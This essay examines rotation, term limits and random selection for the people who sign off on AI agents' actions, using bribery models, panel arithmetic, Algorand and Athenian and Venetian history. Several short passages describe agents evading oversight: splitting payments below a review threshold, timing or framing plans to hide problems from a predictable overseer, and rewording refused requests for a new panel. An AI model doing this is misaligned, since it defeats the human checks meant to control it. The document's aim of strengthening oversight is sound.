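# Rotation, term limits and random selection for the people who approve AI actions

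## Sign-off authority over AI actions and the ways of limiting who holds it

Rotation, term limits and random selection are rules about who holds decision-making power and for how long. City-states, courts and companies have applied them to magistrates, jurors and auditors, mostly because they worried that people who keep the same power for years become hard to remove or start to serve the wrong interests. The same worry now applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. Many organisations let these agents do most of a piece of work but reserve certain decisions for a human. An approver holds sign-off authority, which is the power to allow or refuse an action that cannot lawfully or technically go ahead without approval.

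At the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the approvers are few and senior. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from company disclosures that less than 0.01% of what AI agents do there reaches a human safety reviewer. Humans still decide whether to take steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model or loosening the oversight of other agents. Chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy and a few committees hold that authority. It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leaving to humans.

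Suppose an ordinary firm uses AI agents to prepare payments, contracts and software releases. Small refunds and routine renewals go through automatically, but a payment to a new bank account, a contract that binds the firm for years or a release that reaches customers' systems must wait until one approver accepts it. The firm has trained 60 employees to give that approval. These 60 are the pool from which it may choose its approvers, but only six do the job at any one time. Five of the six have done it for five years, and the sixth has just replaced a colleague who retired.

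### Approving before an action and reviewing after it

No firm can have a person review every agent action, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but a human must review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. The threshold for review matters a good deal. If only payments above 50,000 euros need approval, an agent that splits a larger invoice into two payments below that amount bypasses review, regardless of who the approver is.

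Sign-off differs from most other checking in its timing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. In pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before a consequential action and asks permission. In post-execution review, the agent acts first, and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or carries on. With escalation triggers, the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then halts for human input. A person has sign-off authority only if the agent actually stops and the person can refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request as notification rather than control if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks.

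The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rules for federal agencies, uses an older accounting distinction between preventive controls, which stop an unintended event before it occurs, and detective controls, which discover it afterwards. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly the error can be corrected. In the firm, a reviewer who finds a duplicate payment on Friday can probably recover the money from a regular supplier, but one who finds that Tuesday's release erased customer records can only report the loss. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and to strengthen and speed up detection where prevention is impossible.

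The power to refuse also gives people seeking approval a reason to court an approver that they don't have with a later reviewer, because a refusal or even a delay immediately costs them money. Wrongful refusals are hard to trace, because an approver who blocks a good contract to please a rival supplier leaves almost nothing for an auditor to find, while one who allows a bad payment leaves a transaction.

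Some failures have little to do with who the approver is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an approver who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one of its details. Replacing all six of the firm's approvers would not fix this, because the new ones would see the same high-level plan.

### Entrenchment and capture

Entrenchment is an approver's growing ability to keep their post and resist correction, whoever benefits. An approver is captured when their decisions come to serve the party they are supposed to check, or another interested party. The two often occur together, as when an official stays for decades and takes bribes throughout, but either can occur alone.

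An approver who has handled the firm's software releases for five years can become entrenched without being captured. She wrote the checklist, she trains newcomers, and the manager who appoints approvers asks her whom to appoint. She is honest and favours nobody, but when a colleague thinks one of her standing refusals rests on a mistake, no one feels able to overrule her. The harm is that her errors persist for as long as she stays in the role.

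The newcomer among the six is in his third week of approving contracts, and his manager could replace him today. After a supplier hints at a job, he approves a price clause that he would otherwise have refused. He is captured but not entrenched, so any rule that limits long service would have come too late to stop him.

Approvers can be captured without bribery or bad faith. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), regulators often rotate their staff to prevent "cognitive capture", in which overseers take on the assumptions or blind spots of the people they oversee. For example, an approver who has sat beside the release team for years may come to share its view that customers will put up with a short outage. Regulators' use of rotation doesn't prove that it works.

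In this firm, those being checked include the AI agents themselves, a complication auditors and judges have not faced. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. An approver who never changes would presumably be easier to predict. This is conjecture for now, and changing approvers would help little if all 60 employees skip the same pages.

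Approval fatigue is a different problem from entrenchment or capture. Bengio and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both describe how people who face one confirmation prompt after another stop scrutinising them. A tired approver passes everybody's requests, including those of people who never tried to influence him. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation as a remedy for fatigue, moving people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Having the same six approvers swap work every two hours might well keep them alert, but it would do nothing about entrenchment and almost nothing about capture.

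Firms commonly guard against dishonest approvers by segregating duties, so that the person who authorises a payment does not also hold the money or keep the books. Mitchell and colleagues ask for a similar rule in AI oversight, under which nobody should approve an output from which they benefit. GAO recommends segregation but notes that it cannot rule out fraud, because two or more employees can collude. To collude, people usually need some acquaintance with each other and some confidence about who will be in which post. Limits on who approves, and for how long, are meant to reduce both.

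### The four devices

The firm decides who is eligible to approve AI actions, chooses approvers from that group, distributes requests among them, and eventually ends each person's service. Rotation, term limits and random selection each change only one or two of these steps.

| Device | Definition | In the firm | Step it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Moving people between posts or cases on a schedule, whether or not they may return | Every six months the contracts approver moves to payments | How long they stay in a post, or who gets which case |
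| Term limit | A cap on how long, or how many times, one person may hold a post | Nobody serves as approver for more than two years | How long they stay and, once they reach the cap, who is eligible |
| Random selection, also called sortition | Choosing by lot who holds an office or sits on a panel | Each January a draw picks six approvers from the 60 | Who is chosen |
| Random assignment | Choosing by lot which existing office-holder gets a given case | Software sends each request to one of the six at random | Who gets which case |

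Rotation and term limits differ in whether former approvers can return. If the firm has six seats, one-year terms and a ban on serving twice, it uses up its pool of 60 in ten years. If former approvers can return, the pool never runs out, but they keep their old friendships. The usual compromise is a cooling-off period, the time a person must stay away before returning.

Random selection chooses the approvers by lottery, while random assignment uses a lottery to decide which approver handles each request, and the two are easily confused. Under random assignment alone, the same six approvers could sit for twenty years. A supplier who had won over one of them would reach that person with about one request in six, and the other five would be as entrenched as ever. Under an annual draw alone, all six approvers might change each January, but the supplier could find out which of the new six was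 friendly and send its contracts to that person. Litigants do the same when they file a case so that a preferred judge will hear it. A published rota has this weakness too, since anyone who reads it knows when to submit.

None of the four methods determines who enters the pool, so the manager who decides which employees get the training influences the outcome however many draws are held. Refusals then shrink the list further, which *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes as a well-known problem of sortition. If the busiest engineers always decline, the approvers will be whoever has time. Small draws are also erratic, and six names out of 60 could by bad luck include four from the department that sends in the most requests (the mathematics of panels covers how often this happens).

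Term limits and random assignment therefore each address only one of the two problems. A term limit removes an entrenched approver from her post, though she may go on training her successors. It does nothing about the employee in his third week. Random assignment makes it harder to aim a request at that employee, but it leaves the entrenched approver in her post.

### Lost expertise and lost continuity

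All of these methods except random assignment bring in new approvers, which reduces both expertise and continuity. Expertise is skill at judging a kind of request, such as reading an indemnity clause, spotting a forged invoice or knowing what a database change can break. Continuity is knowledge of a particular matter and its history, including what the last approver refused and why, and what the firm promised the supplier by telephone.

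A skilled newcomer can completely lack continuity. Suppose a contracts lawyer with twenty years' experience becomes an approver on Monday. An agent submits an amendment on ordinary terms, and she approves it. Her predecessor had rejected the same amendment in March because the supplier had missed two deliveries, but the log shows only the word "declined". A better handover of the task and what her predecessor knew about it would have helped her, but more legal training would not. Conversely, a clerk who remembers the March decision may not understand the clause.

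Random assignment also disrupts continuity, even though nobody leaves. If an amendment goes at random to an approver who didn't handle the original contract, the person who knows the contract's history still works there but has no part in the decision.

Long service may not protect the expertise of people who approve the actions of AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from self-reports and from related tasks such as essay writing. If they are right, an approver in her fifth year may know every file and still judge a new one worse than she did at the start. Six months of drafting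 contracts by hand could restore some of her skill, but would interrupt the continuity of her work as an approver. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a milder version, in which the firm sets aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves.

The difference also affects measurement. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers override. This would test skill and attention, but it would reveal little about continuity unless the planted cases had a history that only the previous approver knew.

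### Why the evidence comes from other professions

The best evidence would come from comparing firms that rotate their AI approvers with firms that do not, but the posts are too new and the effects of long tenure take years to appear. Disclosure is also limited. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies publish voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. They also report that nobody has run, or at least made public, a test of the human reviewers behind the automated monitors comparable to the tests of the monitors themselves.

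Auditors, judges, jurors and officials hold a similar power. A company needs its auditor's opinion, an importer needs a customs officer to clear the container, and both have reasons to want someone lenient. Governments have also changed the rules for these people at known dates, or assigned their cases by lot, so researchers can compare outcomes under different arrangements. But the firm's approver may get dozens of requests a day, all from the same agents, with nobody arguing for refusal, while an auditor signs a modest number of opinions a year and a judge usually hears two opposed sides.

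The evidence falls into twelve kinds, each with a main weakness:

- Formal models of bribery, panels and fixed terms: the results hold only if the assumptions do, above all about who can find and pay whom.
- The history of Athens, Venice and Florence: these cities used several devices at once, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.
- Laboratory experiments: the stakes are small and the sessions short.
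- Field studies of inspectors, loan officers and customs officers: the stakes are real, but each study covers a particular agency and its habits.
- Before-and-after studies of mandatory auditor rotation: other rules and market conditions changed in the same years.
- Court data on random case assignment: they show how far judges differ, which is not the same as showing that anyone captured them.
- Jury draws and grand juries: most jurors serve briefly, so they can tell us little about long tenure.
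- Citizens' assemblies: members usually advise, and seldom hold a power to refuse.
- Personnel records of transferred civil servants: superiors often choose whom to move, and those they move may differ from those they leave in place.
- Term-limit laws for elected officials: politicians answer to voters, and approvers do not.
- Accident reports and hospital trials on shift handovers: they concern gaps of hours, and accident reports start from cases that went wrong.
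- Studies of people approving AI output: these come closest to the firm's situation, but they rarely follow the same approver for long.

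## What formal models predict about bribery, random panels and fixed terms

Courts don't enforce bribes, so a supplier and the approver it bribes need another reason to keep their word, usually that they expect to deal with each other again. Rotation weakens that expectation. Economists study this effect with repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same choice in each period.

### When a repeated bribe holds together

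In the simplest version, the supplier pays an official an amount b at the start of each period, and the official then decides whether to do a favour in return. The effort and risk of the favour are as bad for him as losing c. If he keeps the money and does nothing, the supplier never pays him again. He values income one period away at δ times the same income today, where the discount factor δ is below 1. In each period, his employer may also move him to another post, with probability r, which ends the arrangement.

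Cheating earns him b once. Keeping the deal earns him b − c now and again in every later period he reaches. Each of those periods counts for δ(1−r) times the one before it, so the whole stream is worth (b − c) / (1 − δ(1−r)). He keeps the deal if that is at least b, which simplifies to:

δ(1−r) ≥ c/b

If b is 3, c is 2 and δ is 0.9, the deal holds without rotation, because 0.9 is more than two thirds. It fails once r exceeds about 0.26, when the official can expect to serve less than four periods.

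A period in this model is one dealing between the two parties, not a month or a year. Suppose the firm moves its approvers every two years on average. For a supplier with one contract a year, r is about 0.5, and the bribery deal collapses. For a supplier whose invoices come up every week, r is about 0.01, and the deal easily survives. To break the deal with the weekly supplier, the firm would have to move the approver about every three weeks.

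By the same condition, the smallest bribe that keeps an official loyal is c/(δ(1−r)). With c at 2 and δ at 0.9, this rises from 2.2 without rotation to 4.4 when r is 0.5. A supplier who values the favour at 3 then gives up, but one who values it at 50 pays the larger bribe. Rotation therefore removes low-value deals first, which is a problem for a firm that sends only its large or irreversible actions to a human.

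Abbink's laboratory experiment in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* found that bribes fell, as predicted, when he re-matched the pairs every round. But the prediction assumes that the official could keep the bribe without doing the favour. If a friend of both parties holds the money until the favour is done, the briber no longer has to trust the official, so rotation can't prevent the bribe by breaking that trust.

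### Middlemen who stay when the official leaves

*Staff rotation, connection building and intermediaries in corrupt transactions* (Bayar, 2013) adds the cost of getting to know an officer. A client who wants something illegal, such as a permit to build in a forbidden zone, must first spend an amount E on visits and small favours to befriend the officer. If he proves honest or leaves before he can deliver, she has wasted E. Even a corrupt officer who stays can demand everything the permit is worth to her, less the penalty she risks, because only he can issue it and she has already spent E. She foresees this, so she never tries to befriend him. A long relationship can solve this problem, but rotation cuts such relationships short.

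A broker can solve it too, by befriending the officer once and selling the connection to many clients. If the friendship costs 10 and each favour yields 2 after the bribe, a supplier with two requests before the approver moves on would lose 6, while a broker who brings twenty requests from different suppliers would gain 30. Bayar accepts that an office could rotate its staff fast enough to discourage even brokers, but then officers would never stay long enough to become good at the job.

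Hasker and Okten (2008), in *Intermediaries and corruption*, are more pessimistic. In their model, an official who takes a bribe directly from a client delivers only some of the time, and rotation makes him less reliable. Without middlemen, rotation does not reduce the number of people who bribe, because the official has to cut his price in proportion. But fewer of them get what they paid for, so more of the regulation takes effect. Middlemen deal with officials repeatedly, and they can stay in one place and build a reputation for delivering. Once clients can use them, rotation and requiring signatures from several officials may each weaken enforcement. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that officials always keep their bargains with middlemen and that nobody catches them.

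In the firm, the middleman could be a clerk who has run the approval queue for ten years and knows every approver who has served.

### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom (here a worker, not an AI system). In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the principal can tie the worker's pay to the engineer's reports and pay the engineer a flat salary, which gives him no reason to lie. If side deals are possible, the worker offers the engineer a share of what he gains from a clean report, though the bribe need not be money. In the extreme case where the principal has no other measure of quality,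 the reports become worthless and employing the engineer is pointless.

Most of these hidden rewards are favours. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop, and a civil servant who is kind to a defence contractor may later get a job there. Similarly, a release team may make the week easier for an approver who passes doubtful software releases. Neither party can take such a deal to court, so it usually depends on repeated dealings, and Tirole concludes that it becomes easier to enforce the longer the two stay together. One remedy he proposes is making supervisors switch agents relatively often.

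A long relationship with the principal could also keep the supervisor loyal, but Tirole thinks this tie is often weaker than the supervisor's tie to the agent. The agent knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether he kept his side of the deal, while the principal has to guess. Senior people also tend to move more often than those below them. If Tirole is right, a firm that rotates its managers but leaves its approvers in place makes collusion easier.

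Tirole's evidence is mostly what he calls casual empiricism, drawn from French sociology and American defence procurement. He also cites models in which long relationships help the principal, because repeated dealings give better statistical information about how hard people work.

### A known last day

Under a term limit, unlike random rotation, everyone knows when an approver will leave. Suppose he must leave after 24 months. In month 24 he loses nothing by taking a bribe and doing nothing in return, so the supplier does not pay. In month 23 both of them know that no bribe will follow, so he would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In theory, a published end date eliminates bribery that depends on trust, whereas random rotation does so only if r is high enough.

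The result is fragile because cooperation can emerge in a game with a known end if the players are unsure about each other, as Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) showed in work that Tirole points to. A supplier who thinks the approver might be the type to keep corrupt bargains will pay, which gives even an approver who isn't that type a reason to keep them until shortly before he leaves.

A known end date also weakens the approver's incentive to stay honest, which is called the last-period problem. Suppose the post is worth 1 a month more to him than his next-best job, and taking a bribe carries a 20% chance of immediate dismissal. With 24 months left, he would lose 4.8 on average by taking a bribe, so a one-off bribe of 4 does not tempt him. In his final month he would lose only 0.2 on average, so almost any bribe would tempt him. The supplier doesn't need a long relationship with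 him, only a way to pay on delivery. Researchers have looked for the same effect among politicians in their final terms.

The firm could make the end date random. If an approver has a one in 24 chance of leaving each month, his expected remaining time is always 24 months. There is then no known final month to exploit, but repeated bribery becomes workable again. The firm could instead keep the fixed date and hold back part of the approver's pay until a year after he leaves.

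### Panels drawn from a partly compromised pool

Suppose 12 of the firm's 60 eligible employees are compromised, meaning they would pass a harmful request, and the other 48 would refuse it. If the firm draws one approver, the chance of a compromised one is 20%. If it draws three and the majority decides, 3,388 of the 34,220 possible panels, or 9.9%, have a compromised majority. Of those, 3,168 have exactly two compromised members and 220 have three. For a panel of seven, the chance of a compromised majority falls to 2.5%.

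But a firm makes many decisions, and each new draw is another chance to get a bad panel. The table compares outcomes over 50 requests.

| Arrangement | Compromised majority on one request | At least one in 50 requests | Average number in 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent approver | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| One permanent panel of three | 9.9% | 9.9% | 5 |
| New panel of three each time | 9.9% | 99.5% | 5 |
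| New panel of seven each time | 2.5% | 71% | 1.2 |
| New panel of thirteen each time | 0.2% | 10% | 0.1 |

The permanent approver has an 80% chance of being sound for all 50 requests, while a firm that draws a new panel of three for each request will almost certainly draw a compromised one at some point. This is due to the redrawing rather than the panel's size, since a permanent panel of three has a 90% chance of being sound throughout. But a compromised permanent approver would handle all 50 requests.

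If the firm can reverse a bad approval, as with most refunds, it should care about the average number of bad approvals, which new panels of three halve. If one bad approval does irreversible damage and somebody has a harmful request ready at every draw, the permanent approver is safer. But if only one of the 50 requests is harmful and its sender cannot choose when to submit it, new panels are safer even for irreversible actions. The request then has a 9.9% chance of meeting a panel with a compromised majority, compared with a 20% chance of meeting a compromised permanent approver.

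The 80% also assumes that an honest approver stays honest for all 50 requests. People who favour rotation doubt exactly this.

The same counting shows how erratic a small draw can be. If the department that submits the most requests supplies 12 of the 60 names, an annual draw of six will include four or more of its people about 1.2% of the time, or almost 9% of the time if it supplies 20.

### Refused requests that come back

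Suppose a sender whose request fails may submit it again to a new panel of three. The chance of reaching a compromised majority is 9.9% on the first attempt, 18.8% within two attempts, 26.9% within three and more than 50% within seven. An honest permanent approver would refuse every time. One resubmission therefore removes nearly all of the panel's advantage over a permanent approver, and a second makes the panel worse.

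Litigants who refile a case to get a different judge exploit the same weakness, but they pay fees and lose time. An AI agent can reword a request and resend it with almost no effort. Returning every resubmission to the panel that refused it would prevent this, but an honest panel's mistakes would then stand. Allowing one appeal to a new panel of seven would give a chance to correct those mistakes, but it would raise the total chance of a compromised majority from 9.9% to about 12%.

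Cryptographers have met this problem in a different form. In Algorand, a system for keeping a shared record of payments without a central authority, randomly chosen users propose and agree on each new block of payments. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, explain why the previous block alone should not determine the next draw. An adversary with only a thousandth of the money in the system could keep making small changes to a payment until the draw came out in his favour, and so make sure that only users he controlled proposed blocks. They therefore base the draw on a separate number that he cannot influence. A firm would similarly need a draw that does not depend on anything the sender controls, such as the wording of a request or the minute it arrives.

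### Draws that nobody can predict

If the firm draws its approvers in January and publishes the names, suppliers have until December to win them over. The Algorand blockchain leaves a briber almost no time. Each user works out privately whether he has been drawn, and the others find out only when he sends his message with a credential that proves his role. Corrupting him then achieves nothing, because he has already acted. A new committee handles each of the several steps in agreeing on a block. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) calls this player replaceability, meaning that security does not depend on any particular participants staying honest or available. In *Blockene* (2020), a related design for mobile phones, an adversary must choose whom to corrupt knowing only that every citizen is equally likely to sit on the committee.

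A late draw makes bribery much more expensive. If a supplier knows which three people will decide, he needs to bribe two of them. If he has to act before the draw, he needs to bribe 30 of the 60 to have an even chance of a majority. He could save money by promising to pay only those who are drawn, but he would still have to approach all 30. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting him, his risk of exposure rises from 10% when he approaches two people to 79% when he approaches 30.

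A firm could copy only part of this. Algorand's committees are large, and *IRS* (2023) explains that its designers choose the size so that, with high probability, at least two thirds of the members are honest. Chen and Micali imagine millions of users, so successive committees will probably share no members. Two successive panels of three drawn from a pool of 60 would share a member about one time in seven. Secrecy also protects only against a briber who has to find the members, since a member who wants to sell his vote can show the briber his credential before voting.

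Continuity is a further obstacle. Algorand can replace a whole committee between steps because the messages its members have already sent contain everything the next committee needs. The contracts lawyer could not take over from her predecessor as easily, because she did not know why her predecessor had refused an amendment in March.

### Weaknesses that the whole pool shares

Panels also protect against honest mistakes, under certain conditions. Condorcet proved the jury theorem in 1785, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* starts from it. Suppose a group votes between a right and a wrong answer, and each voter is equally likely to be right, is right more than half the time, and errs independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if each approver judges 80% of requests correctly, a panel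 of three is right 90% of the time and a panel of seven 97%.

The independence condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose each approver is still right 80% of the time, but half of the errors have a common cause: in one request out of ten, the flaw is on a page that nobody opens, so every approver misses it. A panel of seven is then right only about 90% of the time, no better than a panel of three independent approvers, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%. If approvers are wrong more often than right, adding people makes the panel less accurate. With independent approvers who are each right 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of seven 29%.

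Discussion among the members does not necessarily help. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* points out that if one piece of information spreads more easily than others, it can drown them out. A summary that an AI system writes at the top of every request could easily do this.

The earlier calculation with 12 compromised employees has the same limitation, because it assumes the weakness is limited to particular people rather than shared by the whole pool.

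### What a lot keeps out

Political theorists have a different argument for choosing people by lot, which concerns reasons rather than probabilities. A lottery does not respond to reasons, so nobody's bad reasons can influence the result. Peter Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010), he examines the common justifications for lotteries: there may be no decisive reason to prefer one option, lots are fair, and they change people's incentives. He finds that all of them depend on the sanitizing effect.

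The theorist Oliver Dowlen makes a similar point using the term "arrationality", according to *Lottery* (2013), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, but he is more interested in power. *Why lot*, by Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues, follows him in grouping lots with term limits, rotation and the division of powers as ways to stop power from concentrating. Candidates can't influence a draw, so whoever is chosen doesn't owe the post to a patron. But Caserta and colleagues also note that a person chosen by lot has no mandate, and therefore no responsibility to the people who would have given it. In the firm, a manager has to answer for appointing a careless approver, but nobody has to answer if that approver was drawn by lot.

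A random draw excludes good reasons for choosing someone as well as bad ones. It stops a manager from picking a friend, but also from picking the best contracts lawyer. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone considers a lottery appropriate when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones. If all 60 employees can judge a refund equally well, the firm loses nothing by drawing lots. But if only four of them can read an indemnity clause, a draw for a single contracts post has a 93% chance of picking someone who can't.

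In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone conclude that random selection contributes most when it picks citizens to act as impartial guardians of a democratic system. An approver is a kind of guardian who checks what others propose, but the job often requires expertise that an ordinary citizen does not have.

The firm can let some good reasons back into the selection by admitting only qualified people to the pool, or by giving each contracts lawyer three tickets and everyone else one. The reviewer complains that Stone treats preventing partiality and giving everyone an equal chance as a single requirement, when a selection can meet one without the other. The three-ticket draw gives people unequal chances, but no supplier or manager can steer the draw itself. The firm would still have to decide who sets the number of tickets, and a manager with that power could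 use it to favour his friends.

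## Athens, Venice and Florence in the historical record

Athens, Venice and Florence each filled powerful posts partly by lottery for well over a century. Their records show how people attacked the lotteries and how the cities then repaired them, but cannot show what would have happened without them.

### How the Athenians drew their juries

In fourth-century Athens, juries of ordinary citizens decided private lawsuits and charges against officials. Most courts had 500 jurors. *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or a pupil in the 320s BC, says the first man to bribe a jury was Anytus, a general on trial for losing the fort of Pylos. Before 403 BC, men who wanted to serve apparently queued at the court and the first arrivals got the seats, so a briber could send his friends early. The Athenians began to reform this system in 403, a few years after the trial, and by about 370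 they were selecting jurors by lot with a machine called the kleroterion. *The Athenian Constitution* doesn't claim that Anytus's bribe caused the change, but it says several steps in the procedure were meant to prevent tampering.

The machine was a stone slab with columns of slots cut into its face and a tube down one side. Archaeologists have found fragments of several, though not the part that released the dice. Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe used two machines with five columns each. A court day began as follows:

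1. Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his home district and one of ten letters, which split the jurors of his tribe into ten sections of about equal size. He dropped it into the chest for his letter.
2. A servant shook the chests, and a senior magistrate, the archon, drew one ticket from each. The owner of that ticket became a juror and hung the other tickets from his chest in the column with the same letter.
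3. The archon put black and white dice into the tube, with one white die for every five jurors he needed. Each die decided the fate of one row of five tickets. If it was white, all five men served, and if it was black, all five went home.
4. Each chosen juror drew a counter from a vase. The letter on it told him which court to join, and the archon dropped his ticket into that court's chest.
5. An attendant gave him a staff in the colour of his court, which also had that colour painted above its door. A juror who slipped into the wrong court would give himself away.
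6. Once the courts were full, another draw decided which magistrate presided over which court.

If three courts of 500 sat on the same day, each tribe supplied 150 jurors, 75 from each of its two machines. The archon therefore needed 15 white dice per machine, one for each row of five jurors. If 100 men had hung their tickets on a machine, they filled 20 rows, and he added five black dice for the other five rows.

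The second draw, in step 4, made up for a weakness in the first. The first draw chose or dismissed all five men in a row together, so friends who shared a row could serve together. But with three courts sitting, the second draw would put all five in the same court only about once in 80 times. Aristotle explains that this draw made it impossible for anyone to collect jurors of his choice in a particular court. At dawn, a briber didn't know who would serve, in which court or under which magistrate, and he needed 251 jurors for a majority of 500. A late draw gives the same protection in the formal models.

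The Athenians also worried about the people who ran the draw. They drew lots to choose the man who hung the tickets, because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results. For the same reason, they drew lots among the jurors to choose who would count the votes and who would run the water clock that timed the speeches.

An Athenian jury that had met only that morning knew nothing about the history of a case. In many private suits, an arbitrator had heard the dispute first. If a party appealed, the arbitrator sealed the evidence, pleadings and relevant laws in two urns, and the jury could consider only what was in them. So nobody needed to remember what had happened earlier, unlike in the firm, where the log entry is only "declined".

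Aristotle reports two other reforms. The Athenians once let local districts fill certain offices by lot, but the districts sold them, so the city moved most of these draws to the larger tribes. The Council of 500 used to approve the plans for public buildings and the contract for the robe of Athena, until people decided that it showed favouritism and gave the job to a jury drawn by lot. This moved sign-off authority from people who held it for a year to people who held it for a day. Aristotle doesn't record whether the favouritism stopped.

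### Short terms, elected generals and public slaves

The Council prepared the business of the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, which could vote only on matters the Council had already considered. Each tribe supplied 50 councillors, drawn by lot for one year. A man could serve on the Council at most twice in his life and could hold most other civilian offices only once. Each tribe's 50 members took a turn in charge of the Council for about five weeks. Every day they drew lots for a president, who held the public seal and the keys to the treasuries and archives for one night and one day, and could never be president again. Because the Council had 500 seats to fill each year and no one could serve more than two years, Athens needed on average at least 250 new councillors every year.

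The Athenians elected ten generals a year instead of choosing them by lot, and could re-elect them any number of times. They also elected the military treasurer, the superintendent of springs and the builders of warships. They seem to have avoided the lottery where incompetence would do the most harm, though Aristotle doesn't give this as the reason. Elections didn't guarantee competence, however. Aristotle writes that in one period of the fifth century the generals had no military experience and owed their posts to their families, and that expeditions repeatedly lost two or three thousand men.

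Athenian generals could stay for years, but they were easy to remove. Ten times a year the Assembly voted on whether they were doing their duty, and a general who lost the vote went on trial. A firm could similarly keep its only contracts lawyer in her post but hold a vote several times a year on whether she should continue. This would help against entrenchment only if the voters felt free to vote against her.

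Athenian officials chosen by lot faced the same regular votes, an examination before they took office and an audit afterwards. If the audit led to a conviction for embezzlement or bribery, they repaid ten times the amount. So even if these officials were unusually honest, nobody could tell how much of this was due to the lottery, the one-year terms or the fear of the audit.

Almost all officials left after a year, so someone else had to know how the city's business worked. Slaves owned by the city, the *dēmosioi*, had much of this knowledge. In *The Single Body of the City*, Ismard (2014) argues that they did the administrative work that fell outside the rotation of magistrates and were the only bureaucracy a Greek city ever had. In *Democracy's Slaves*, Ismard writes that they worked as court clerks, archivists and accountants. Aristotle describes a public clerk, probably one of these slaves,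 who kept the tablets that recorded what people owed the city. On the day a payment fell due, he gave only that day's tablets to the ten receivers, officials chosen by lot, who crossed off the debts in front of the Council. He kept the rest apart so that nobody could cross off a debt before the debtor had paid.

Athens thus relied on expert slaves for continuity and gave authority to citizens. Demont (2015) explains in *L'esclave-expert et le citoyen*, a review of Ismard's work, that Athens honoured these experts but denied them any power to decide, and so protected the democracy from its specialists. A reviewer in sehepunkte (2016) has reservations about Ismard's view that their knowledge brought them little influence because they remained outsiders. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from inscriptions, and ancient writers rarely described administrative work. Plato did consider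 whether clerks might be rivals to the true statesman, though the speakers in his dialogue dismiss the idea because clerks are servants.

No organisation should copy Athens' use of enslaved clerks, and the arrangement's apparent success may have depended on their enslavement. A clerk who has run a firm's approval queue for ten years also has knowledge without authority, but he is a free employee who can befriend approvers, take a job with a supplier or become a manager. If the Athenian clerks' low status kept them from gaining influence, taking away the modern clerk's vote would not be enough to limit his.

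### The election of the doge

Venice chose its head of state, the doge, for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, it used a ten-stage procedure that changed little. Only members of the Great Council, a body of noblemen, could take part, and they had to be at least 30. There were 480 of them in 1268.

| Stage | Who acted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The eligible members of the Great Council | Lot | 30 people |
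| 2 | The 30 | Lot | 9 people |
| 3 | The 9 | Vote, with 7 approvals for each person | 40 people |
| 4 | The 40 | Lot | 12 people |
| 5 | The 12 | Vote, with 9 approvals for each person | 25 people |
| 6 | The 25 | Lot | 9 people |
| 7 | The 9 | Vote, with 7 approvals for each person | 45 people |
| 8 | The 45 | Lot | 11 people |
| 9 | The 11 | Vote, with 9 approvals for each person | 41 people |
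| 10 | The 41 | Vote, with 25 approvals | The doge |

When Venice elected its Doge, no two members of one family could sit in the same group of electors. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the aim was to stop a family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. The Venetians also shut the electors away during the election.

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analysed what the procedure achieves if the nobles belong to two factions and nobody changes sides. The lots prevent anyone from predicting who will be among the final 41, so a briber can't target them in advance. The votes then favour the larger faction. If it gets seven of the nine places at stage 2, it can choose all 40 people at stage 3 and, provided it has at least 43 members, control every later stage. If each faction has at least three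 of the nine, neither can reach seven approvals alone, so they have to negotiate. With 480 electors, negotiation is more likely than not to be necessary once the smaller faction has 138 members (about 29%).

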